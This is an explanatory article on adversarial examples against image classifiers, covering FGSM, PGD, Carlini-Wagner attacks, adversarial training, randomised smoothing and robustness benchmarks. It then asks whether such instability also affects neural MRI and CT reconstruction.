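# Adversarial examples in image classification and whether they carry over to image reconstruction and other inverse problems

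## What are adversarial examples and inverse problems?

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that neural networks misclassified photographs after changes that people could hardly see. Most later research also concerns image classification. But neural networks are also used to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, for instance when a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner has recorded only part of the data from a full scan. Recovering an image from such measurements is an inverse problem. Researchers have disagreed about whether the vulnerability of classifiers carries over to inverse problems. The question matters in medicine, where a false detail in a scan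 may lead to a false diagnosis.

### Classifiers and perturbation budgets

A computer represents an image x as a list of pixel brightnesses, which we can scale to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier uses this list to compute a score (or logit) for each category. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and that users read as probabilities. The label is the category with the highest score. Even if the scores vary smoothly with the image, the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal.

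Suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images "left" if the first pixel is brighter and "right" if the second is. Its decision boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, where the pixels are equally bright. The image (0.51, 0.50) gets the label "left". Lowering the first pixel by 0.006 and raising the second by the same amount changes the label to "right", although no one looking at the two images would notice a difference. The boundaries of real networks lie in spaces with many thousands of dimensions, so an attacker needs a way to find the direction in which a boundary is close.

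Most attack algorithms for classifiers use the gradient of the loss, the number that training reduces. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can use the same calculation, with the weights held fixed, to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker can use these derivatives to determine which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest.

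A perturbation δ counts as small if its size, measured by a norm, stays within a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, max|δᵢ|. The two can differ widely. In a greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit file can store, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1. Changing just one pixel from black to white also gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, but the ℓ∞ norm is then 1, which is 255 times as large as before.

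Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using ℓ∞ on the grounds that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of the file or sensor. However, neither norm is a good measure of how similar two images look to people, as *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges. That paper adds that slight geometric transformations can also produce adversarial examples. Researchers still use the norms in the hope that results from the simplified problem will extend to more realistic ones.

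### Measurements that leave the image open

In an inverse problem the starting point is a set of measurements

y = Ax + e,

where x is the true image, e is noise, and A is the forward operator, the map from image to measurements that the physics of the device determines. In many imaging methods engineers know A precisely, although a patient who moves during the scan, for example, makes it uncertain.

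An MRI scanner's receiver coil measures points in the Fourier transform of the image, which gives the strengths of the wave patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to the image. This space of frequencies is called k-space. If the scanner records all of k-space up to some maximum frequency, an inverse Fourier transform yields the image. A full scan can easily take more than 30 minutes, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a large public collection of raw scans for reconstruction research. To shorten the scan, operators record only part of k-space, and A is then a Fourier transform followed by a mask that keeps only the recorded points. In one test case in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020), the mask left 10,941 measurements for an image of 65,536 pixels, about a sixth. Clinical scanners use several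 coils, each most sensitive to one region of the body, which adds measurements but doesn't change the form of the equation.

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through the body from many angles. Each measurement is a line integral, the total absorption along one straight line, and the Radon transform maps an image to its line integrals. Jin, McCann and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Inverse Problems in Imaging* that cutting the number of angles, or views, twentyfold also cuts the radiation dose twentyfold. Genzel and colleagues used 60 views, which gave 21,780 measurements for the same 65,536 pixels.

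When there are fewer measurements than pixels, the measurements don't determine a unique image. If the only measurement of the two-pixel image is the sum of its pixels, y = x₁ + x₂, then the images (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) all give y = 1, and no processing of y can tell them apart. They differ by multiples of (1, −1), and adding any such multiple to an image leaves the sum unchanged. These multiples form the null space of A, the set of image changes that A maps to zero.

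In accelerated MRI, the null space consists of all patterns built only from the skipped frequencies. The mask just described skips 54,595 of 65,536 frequencies. A reconstruction's content at those frequencies comes entirely from assumptions about what images look like. If those assumptions add a realistic detail that the true image lacks, or remove a real one, the result is a hallucination.

An inverse problem can be difficult even when its solution is unique, because a small measurement error can cause a large error in the solution. Adding a second measurement, y₂ = x₁ + 1.01x₂, to the toy problem gives two equations in two unknowns, so x₂ = 100(y₂ − y₁). But an error of 0.01 in y₂ changes x₂ by 1, the full range from black to white, and changes x₁ by 1 in the opposite direction. The amplification, the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input, is √2/0.01,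 or about 141. The largest amplification near a given point is the local Lipschitz constant there. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) defines a problem as well-posed if a unique solution exists and depends continuously on the data. The second measurement makes the toy problem well-posed by making its solution unique, but the measurements are still useless unless the noise is tiny.

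### Solvers, classical and learned

A solver is any method that maps measurements y to a reconstructed image, written Rec(y). Classical solvers do not train on example images. They search for an image that fits the data and also has some property that most images share. Total-variation (TV) minimisation relies on the fact that images consist largely of even areas separated by edges, so that most neighbouring pixels differ little. If x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, the total variation is

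TV(x) = Σ √( (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² ),

and the solver returns the image with the smallest TV(x) among those for which ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η, where η is the assumed noise level. For the two-pixel image with sum 1 and no noise, the answer is (0.5, 0.5), the image without an edge. This is a very stable answer, since an error in y changes each pixel by only half as much, but if the true image was (0.2, 0.8) it is also wrong. On real scans, as Zbontar and colleagues observe, TV minimisation has a tendency to remove detail.

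Wavelet sparsity works on a similar principle. Wavelets are short wave-like patterns of various sizes and positions, and most images are close to a sum of relatively few of them. The solver minimises ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖Hx‖₁, where H computes the wavelet coefficients, ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute values, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to fit. In *Stable image reconstruction using total variation minimization*, Needell and Ward (2012) used both approaches to reconstruct a test photograph from 20% of its Fourier coefficients, and TV minimisation gave a better picture than the simplest wavelets did.

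A reconstruction network learns from pairs of measurements and true images. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs are close to the true images on average. In the simplest common design, a fixed formula first produces a crude reconstruction. For MRI this is the zero-filled image, made by setting the unrecorded points of k-space to zero and inverting the Fourier transform. For CT it is filtered back projection, which filters each view and spreads it back across the image along the lines of the X-rays. Both leave artefacts when data are missing. The crude image then goes through a U-Net, a convolutional network that cleans it up by shrinking it in stages and enlarging it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. The version by Jin and colleagues computes the difference between the crude image and the good one, and reconstructs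 a 512 × 512 pixel image in less than a second. The basic design does not force the cleaned image to agree with the measurements.

Unrolled networks bring the measurements back in at every stage. They take an iterative algorithm, cut it off after a fixed number of steps and put learned components into each step. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, give the following form for one step:

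xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜAᵀ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ).

Here Axₜ − y is the mismatch between the current image and the data, Aᵀ converts it into an image, and subtracting αₜ times that image moves xₜ towards agreement with y. The last term is a convolutional network that removes noise and artefacts. Training sets all the αₜ and network weights together. The final image may not agree exactly with the data, because each subtraction only reduces the mismatch and the learned term can increase it again.

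Other designs include AUTOMAP, an early MRI network that contains no forward operator and uses examples to learn the entire mapping from k-space to image. Diffusion models, which generate new images by gradually removing noise, can provide a learned description of what plausible images look like.

### The guarantee from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering signals from fewer measurements than unknowns, and for some classical solvers it limits the damage that noise can do. The central stability bound is

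‖Rec(y) − x‖₂ ≤ C·η for every e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved this bound for a solver that picks the signal with the smallest ‖x‖₁ among those that fit the data to within η. The bound holds for every e of the permitted size, so it covers deliberately chosen noise as well as random noise. In one of their examples C is about 8.82, so the error may still be almost nine times as large as the noise. They also argue that no method can do fundamentally better than an error proportional to the noise level.

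The theorem needs two assumptions. The signal must be sparse, with at most S non-zero entries, either directly or in a suitable basis such as wavelets. And A must roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector v, a condition known as restricted isometry:

(1 − δ)‖v‖₂² ≤ ‖Av‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖₂².

The smallest δ that works for vectors with up to S non-zero entries is written δ_S, and the theorem applies when δ_3S + 3δ_4S is less than 2. This condition in effect keeps sparse vectors out of the null space. Measuring only the sum of two pixels does not meet it, because the vector (1, −1) has two non-zero entries and lies in the null space. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with one bright pixel, therefore give identical data. For signals that are only approximately sparse, there is a further error term, which depends on all but the S largest entries and remains even without noise.

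A random choice of k-space points satisfies the condition with overwhelming probability as long as S is at most a constant times m/(log N)⁶, where m is the number of measurements and N is the number of pixels. With 10,941 measurements and 65,536 pixels, m/(log N)⁶ is about 0.006. So unless the constant is enormous, the theorem only describes how stability scales with size and gives no guarantee for a scan of this size.

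The standard theory does not apply to TV minimisation either. Needell and Ward note that a solver can recover the differences between neighbouring pixels almost perfectly and still get the image badly wrong, since one false difference in a corner may shift every other pixel. They proved a bound for TV, but it holds only for measurements constructed in a particular way and includes an extra factor that grows logarithmically with the number of pixels. Taking slightly more measurements removes this factor. *Stable Image Reconstruction via Two-Parameter Power-Scale Variation Minimization* (2026) derives a stability result for a generalised form of TV minimisation. Standard reconstruction networks have no such bound, which is why Genzel and colleagues regard experiments on their robustness as crucial.

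### Two attack problems

An attack on a classifier starts from an image x with correct label c and looks for a perturbation δ such that

label(x + δ) ≠ c, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, the attacker maximises the loss within the budget. The attacker can also drop the budget and search for the smallest δ that changes the label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats these as two separate strategies.

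An attack on a solver looks for worst-case noise, the perturbation within a budget that does most damage to that solver:

maximise ‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖₂ over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

The perturbation e enters the measurements, for instance the k-space data, and the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to e replaces the loss gradient. The search can stop before it reaches the true maximum error, so Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, warn against ranking solvers strictly by the damage an attack finds. They acknowledge that an MRI scanner is a closed system in which nobody tampers with the data, but they study worst cases because faulty coils and moving patients also disturb the measurements. A perturbation computed for one solver transfers if it also harms another.

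An attack on a classifier either makes the label wrong or does not, so an experimenter can report the share of images whose label changed under a given limit on the noise. In reconstruction, the error is usually above zero even without added noise, and no particular error value separates right from wrong. Genzel and colleagues therefore had to choose their own measure. They plotted the relative error against the relative noise level, attacked TV minimisation in the same way for comparison, and stopped at the noise level where the TV image no longer looked acceptable to them. Other measures are defensible, and groups that attacked similar networks have reached opposite conclusions about whether the networks are less stable than classical solvers.

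Error can also be measured in different ways. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10·log₁₀(max(x)²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared pixel error, so a gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller MSE. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, variance and covariance of two images in small windows, and equals 1 if the images are identical. The reconstruction with the highest PSNR does not always have the highest SSIM. When Zbontar and colleagues ran TV minimisation on single-coil knee scans without fat suppression, using an eighth of the usual data, PSNR was highest at a smoothing weight of 0.1 and SSIM at 0.01.

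## How easily are image classifiers fooled, and how well do defences work?

Image classifiers without a defence are very easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied, including AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but a large share failed under careful testing. Even the best-scoring network on the main public leaderboard misclassifies, under attack, about a quarter of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

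### How attacks find a perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that made the network assign l to x + δ, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised

a‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

instead. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in l. They adjusted the weight a until the label changed. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit file.

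Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, accuracy was still 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits.

Solving an optimisation problem for every image is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Close to x, the loss L changes by approximately Σgᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

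δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c)),

where c is the correct label. For three pixels with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the perturbation is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the loss rises by about 0.008. The amount is tiny, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels and each adds its share.

In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, and the network GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. This ε corresponds to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values. On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. This ε is much larger, but MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and people can still read the digits easily.

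FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope across the whole budget, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The update is

δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ₋₁, c)) ).

The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget ε. Each step moves every pixel by α, and the projection then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 to attack images during training, so a pixel can cross the allowed range from one end to the other in eight steps.

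Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), changed the quantity that the attacker optimises. One version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + a · max( Z_c − max_{j≠c} Z_j, 0 ),

where Z_c is the network's score for the correct label at x + δ and the Z_j are its scores for the other labels. The bracket contains the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival, and the term reaches zero once the rival has caught up. From then on, only the size of the perturbation counts.

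Using scores instead of probabilities helps when the network is very confident. If the correct label's score is 20 higher than that of its only serious rival, its probability is so close to 1 that the usual loss is about 0.000000002. The loss is then almost flat, and rounding errors can wipe out its gradient, but the difference between the scores still has a usable slope. Later attacks combine PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, tested their networks with 40 PGD steps on this loss.

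### Attackers who cannot see the weights

All these attacks need the network's weights to calculate gradients. Keeping the weights secret offers only partial protection, because perturbations computed for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two MNIST networks of different sizes that both classified every training image correctly. Perturbations computed for the larger network caused the smaller one to misclassify 20.3% of the images, and those computed for the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify 6.6%. Gaussian noise of a larger size caused no errors in either network. Some perturbations also transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

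An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, or download a public one, compute perturbations for it and send the altered images to the hidden classifier. A success rate of 6.6% or 20.3% is well below the 100% of a direct attack, but it may be enough for someone who can try many images. If the hidden system also returns its scores, the attacker can skip the substitute, make random changes to an image and keep those that lower the score of the correct label.

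Attackers also don't need access to the digital file. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) reports that Brown and colleagues developed a method for printing stickers that fool a classifier. An attacker can put such a sticker in view of the camera. Unlike the panda perturbation, a sticker is plainly visible. It changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so an ℓ∞ budget of a few brightness steps doesn't describe the attack, and a defence designed for such a budget may be useless against it.

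### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train the network on attacked images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget, instead of the average loss on clean images:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,c₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), c) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over images and their correct labels. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights to approximately solve the inner maximisation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Since the harmful perturbations change along with the weights, it must compute new ones for every batch.

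Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version, which gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size was almost useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. A random perturbation is unlikely to line up with the direction that harms the network most, so the network rarely encounters the difficult cases. (Whether noise is equally useless for training solvers is a separate matter.)

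The defence also reduced transfer, though not to zero. Perturbations computed for the original network caused the adversarially trained one to misclassify 19.6% of images, while those computed for the adversarially trained network caused the original to misclassify 40.9%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Adversarial training has two main drawbacks. First, it takes more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much. Second, it only covers the kind of perturbation used in training, so a network trained against small ℓ∞ changes may remain vulnerable to other changes, such as rotations. Even for the perturbations it covers, it doesn't prove that the network is robust, because PGD may miss the worst one.

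### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work because they stopped the attack algorithm from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no direction in which to change the pixels. But a slightly larger change can push many pixels to the next level, and the network may be as easy to fool as before.

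Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how to get around it. For a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the real defence when computing the output but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest such function returns its input unchanged. For a defence that alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Attacks tailored to a particular defence are called adaptive attacks.

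How well a defence appears to work can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the image and then applies a bilateral filter, which smooths even areas but preserves edges. Without any defence, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 74.5% of clean images correctly, but only 3.5% under FGSM and 0.2% under a stronger attack with a budget of about 8/255. The noise and filter raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 36.5%, but it fell to 18.9% when the attack averaged over the random noise.

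So about half of the apparent gain came from the attack's failure to account for randomness, and about half remained when the attack did account for it. Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training in a much larger network. That network's accuracy was 74.32% under an ordinary attack, slightly above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues had reached without randomness. Under the version of the attack that accounts for the noise, it was 73.00%, slightly below their result. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter hides gradients to some extent, but their method still improved accuracy under an attack they designed to bypass this effect.

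The usual test for comparing defences is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and requires no tuning by the user. One of the attacks does not use gradients, which helps to expose defences that only hide them. *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, notes that the ensemble improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications, meaning that most defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

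A late-2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard lists each network's robust accuracy, the share of CIFAR-10 test images it still classifies correctly after an attack, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%. Four other proposed defences scored between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as an undefended network, which classified 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0% under attack.

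AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it tests, so it can still overestimate the strength of an unusual one. RobustBench therefore generally excludes networks that involve randomness, run an optimisation loop for each image, or have gradients that are zero almost everywhere. It also welcomes results from adaptive attacks. These can also overestimate a defence's strength, as Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed by breaking many defences whose developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

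### A guarantee from noise

Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each one and takes a majority vote.

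Suppose the winning label receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half. If an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation of ℓ2 norm r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r. Some copies may cross a decision boundary, but most of the cloud still overlaps with its old position. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, which reduces the share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

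where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share remains above one half as long as r is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, R is about 0.32, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.32 can change the outcome of the vote, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The user can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

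However, the certified budgets are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than five times the radius in the example. To certify a radius of 1.74 with the same amount of noise, p would have to be within about two parts in a trillion of 1, which nobody could verify by sampling. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes and p tends to fall. The method is also slow because it runs the classifier many times per image.

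### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared undefended networks with all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the most robust network for each test. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Test and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
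| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On ImageNet, an attacker who may change each colour value by at most four brightness steps can raise the error rate of the most robust network from 21% to 38%. All four networks use the MeanSparse method, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, and Bunzel notes that the leaderboards contain nothing newer. Progress on CIFAR-10 had already slowed before then. The best score rose by about 22 percentage points from Madry and colleagues' network to the leading network of late 2020, and by about 9 points over the next four years.

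Bartoldson and colleagues looked into whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

to the results, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. (A further term accounts for the quality of the artificial images.) The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. According to the fit, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Approaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

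That ceiling partly reflects a flaw in the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, the answers suggested that human accuracy would also be around 90%, because the original label no longer fitted what people saw in about a tenth of the images. The images are tiny, and perturbations computed for a robust network tend to change visible shapes. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, we should compare the current 75% with a realistic maximum of about 90%, not 100%.

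### Have scale and vision-language models removed the weakness?

Most networks in use have never had adversarial training, so it matters whether ordinary training on more data also helps. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks were visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same object. The attacks used no gradients or perturbation budget. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change.

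Training on ten times as much data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the whole range, would reduce failures only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger drop of 13.4 points, but the two effects are hard to separate because larger models also tended to have more training data. The selection of images mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many images. Six people who classified images covered with one of the patterns were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while several of the models did much worse.

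In these results, the attacker chooses changes without knowing the model. Ordinary training, even at large scale, has given no protection against gradient attacks in some tests. OpenAI's vision-language model CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it classifies a photograph by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", matches best. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Double Visual Defense*, 2025), gradient attacks with a budget of 4/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 0%.

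Adversarial training helps CLIP as it does ordinary classifiers, and it seems to help more at scale. Earlier attempts to protect CLIP trained the finished model further on attacked ImageNet photographs. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best of these had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. Wang and colleagues instead trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using about a billion image–caption pairs from the web, and it reached 60.0%. This is close to the 62.12% of the best ImageNet network on RobustBench, though the two figures come from different evaluations.

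*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders for language models that answer questions about pictures. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image–caption pairs gave the best balance between performance on clean and attacked images, while large-scale adversarial training on images alone was not enough.

But training at this scale takes a lot of compute, and methods that need less are still far behind. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes how to adapt a pretrained CLIP model using attacked web images and their captions. The adapted model's robust accuracy averaged 38.39% over a range of datasets at a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. So larger datasets and vision-language models have not removed the weakness, and the largest gains have come from applying the existing defence to them.

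### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Every robust network in the table above is less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one. Part of that difference comes from architecture, since the most accurate undefended networks often use different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a closely related architecture. In these comparisons, the robust networks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at the ℓ∞ budgets in the table.

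These averages warrant some caution because Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from publications and model collections instead of training the networks under identical conditions, and about half of the matches are only approximate. The averages also include old networks, and on ImageNet the mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. In two cases the robust network was about 0.4 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

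Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy on clean images is unavoidable. In a simplified example, one large feature of an image indicates the correct one of two classes 90% of the time. Each of several thousand pixels is also, on average, 0.01 brighter than grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, with independent random variation. A single pixel is weak evidence of the class, but the average of all the pixels identifies it almost perfectly. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can shift every pixel from the typical value of one class to that of the other. A classifier that must withstand this attack has to ignore the pixels and rely on the large feature, so its accuracy on clean images falls to 90%.

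More data would not help in this example, because the conflict lies in the task itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy with unlimited data in a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Such proofs show that a trade-off can exist, but not how large it is for photographs.

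Adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on MNIST, the error rate on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and in a larger network from 1.14% to about 0.78%. They concluded that the attacked images kept the network from overfitting its training set. MNIST is a very easy task, though, and adversarial training has mostly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a more recent exception, Stalder and colleagues added their noise and filter to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.12% to 90.52%, and robust accuracy rose from 64.40% to 70.9% under the attack that accounts for randomness.

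Another objection is that the usual definition of robustness requires a classifier to keep its label even when an attack changes the correct one. In the earlier example of two-pixel images, a budget of 0.01 allows an attacker to turn (0.51, 0.50) into (0.50, 0.51), which changes the correct label from "left" to "right". A robust classifier must still answer "left", so it cannot be both robust and correct near the boundary. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition could reconcile robustness and accuracy. The attacked CIFAR-10 images that people no longer recognised suggest that the problem also occurs in practice, but they made up only about a tenth of the total, and most of the remaining errors are real failures.

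Wang and colleagues also dispute that a defence has to greatly reduce accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On clean ImageNet photographs, ΔCLIP was 74.8% accurate, less than two points below OpenAI's model. But ΔCLIP is a larger network with more training data, which may hide some of the loss in accuracy. The result also depends on the test set. On a collection of sketches, ΔCLIP was more accurate than OpenAI's model, with 68.3% against 61.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers found difficult, it scored only 46.1% against 77.5%.

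## Which causes of classifier vulnerability also apply to reconstruction?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why small perturbations fool classifiers, and these have different implications for solvers. Both sides of the dispute over reconstruction emphasise that solvers, unlike classifiers, have no decision boundary. This difference matters less than how small changes add up and which patterns training rewards.

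### A shared premise with two conclusions

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six reconstruction networks for MRI and CT and found that tiny perturbations caused severe artefacts in four of them. They call this instability "totally unrelated" to the vulnerability of classifiers. A function that decides whether an image contains a cat has to jump from no to yes somewhere, so it is discontinuous. But reconstruction from Fourier data can be done with stable, accurate methods whose output depends continuously on the measurements. Antun and colleagues therefore find it paradoxical that deep learning produces unstable methods for this task.

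Genzel and colleagues start from the same contrast. A classifier maps images to a few discrete labels, which creates a vulnerable boundary, whereas a solver performs regression, predicting continuous values. They add that robust algorithms exist for many inverse problems and often serve as templates for reconstruction networks, so they doubt that instability is a general property of such networks. After their experiments, they concluded that adversarial examples do not "naturally carry over" from classification to solvers.

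The premise is too weak to support either the paradox or the doubt, because continuity rules out jumps but doesn't limit steepness. For example, a function can equal 0 for negative t, rise as 1000t until t = 0.001, and stay at 1 from then on. It is continuous, but a perturbation of 0.001 can change its value from 0 to 1. The two-pixel problem with an amplification of 141 also has a continuous solution, but an error of 0.01 in one measurement turns a black pixel white. A stable solver needs a small Lipschitz constant, which a continuous network may not have.

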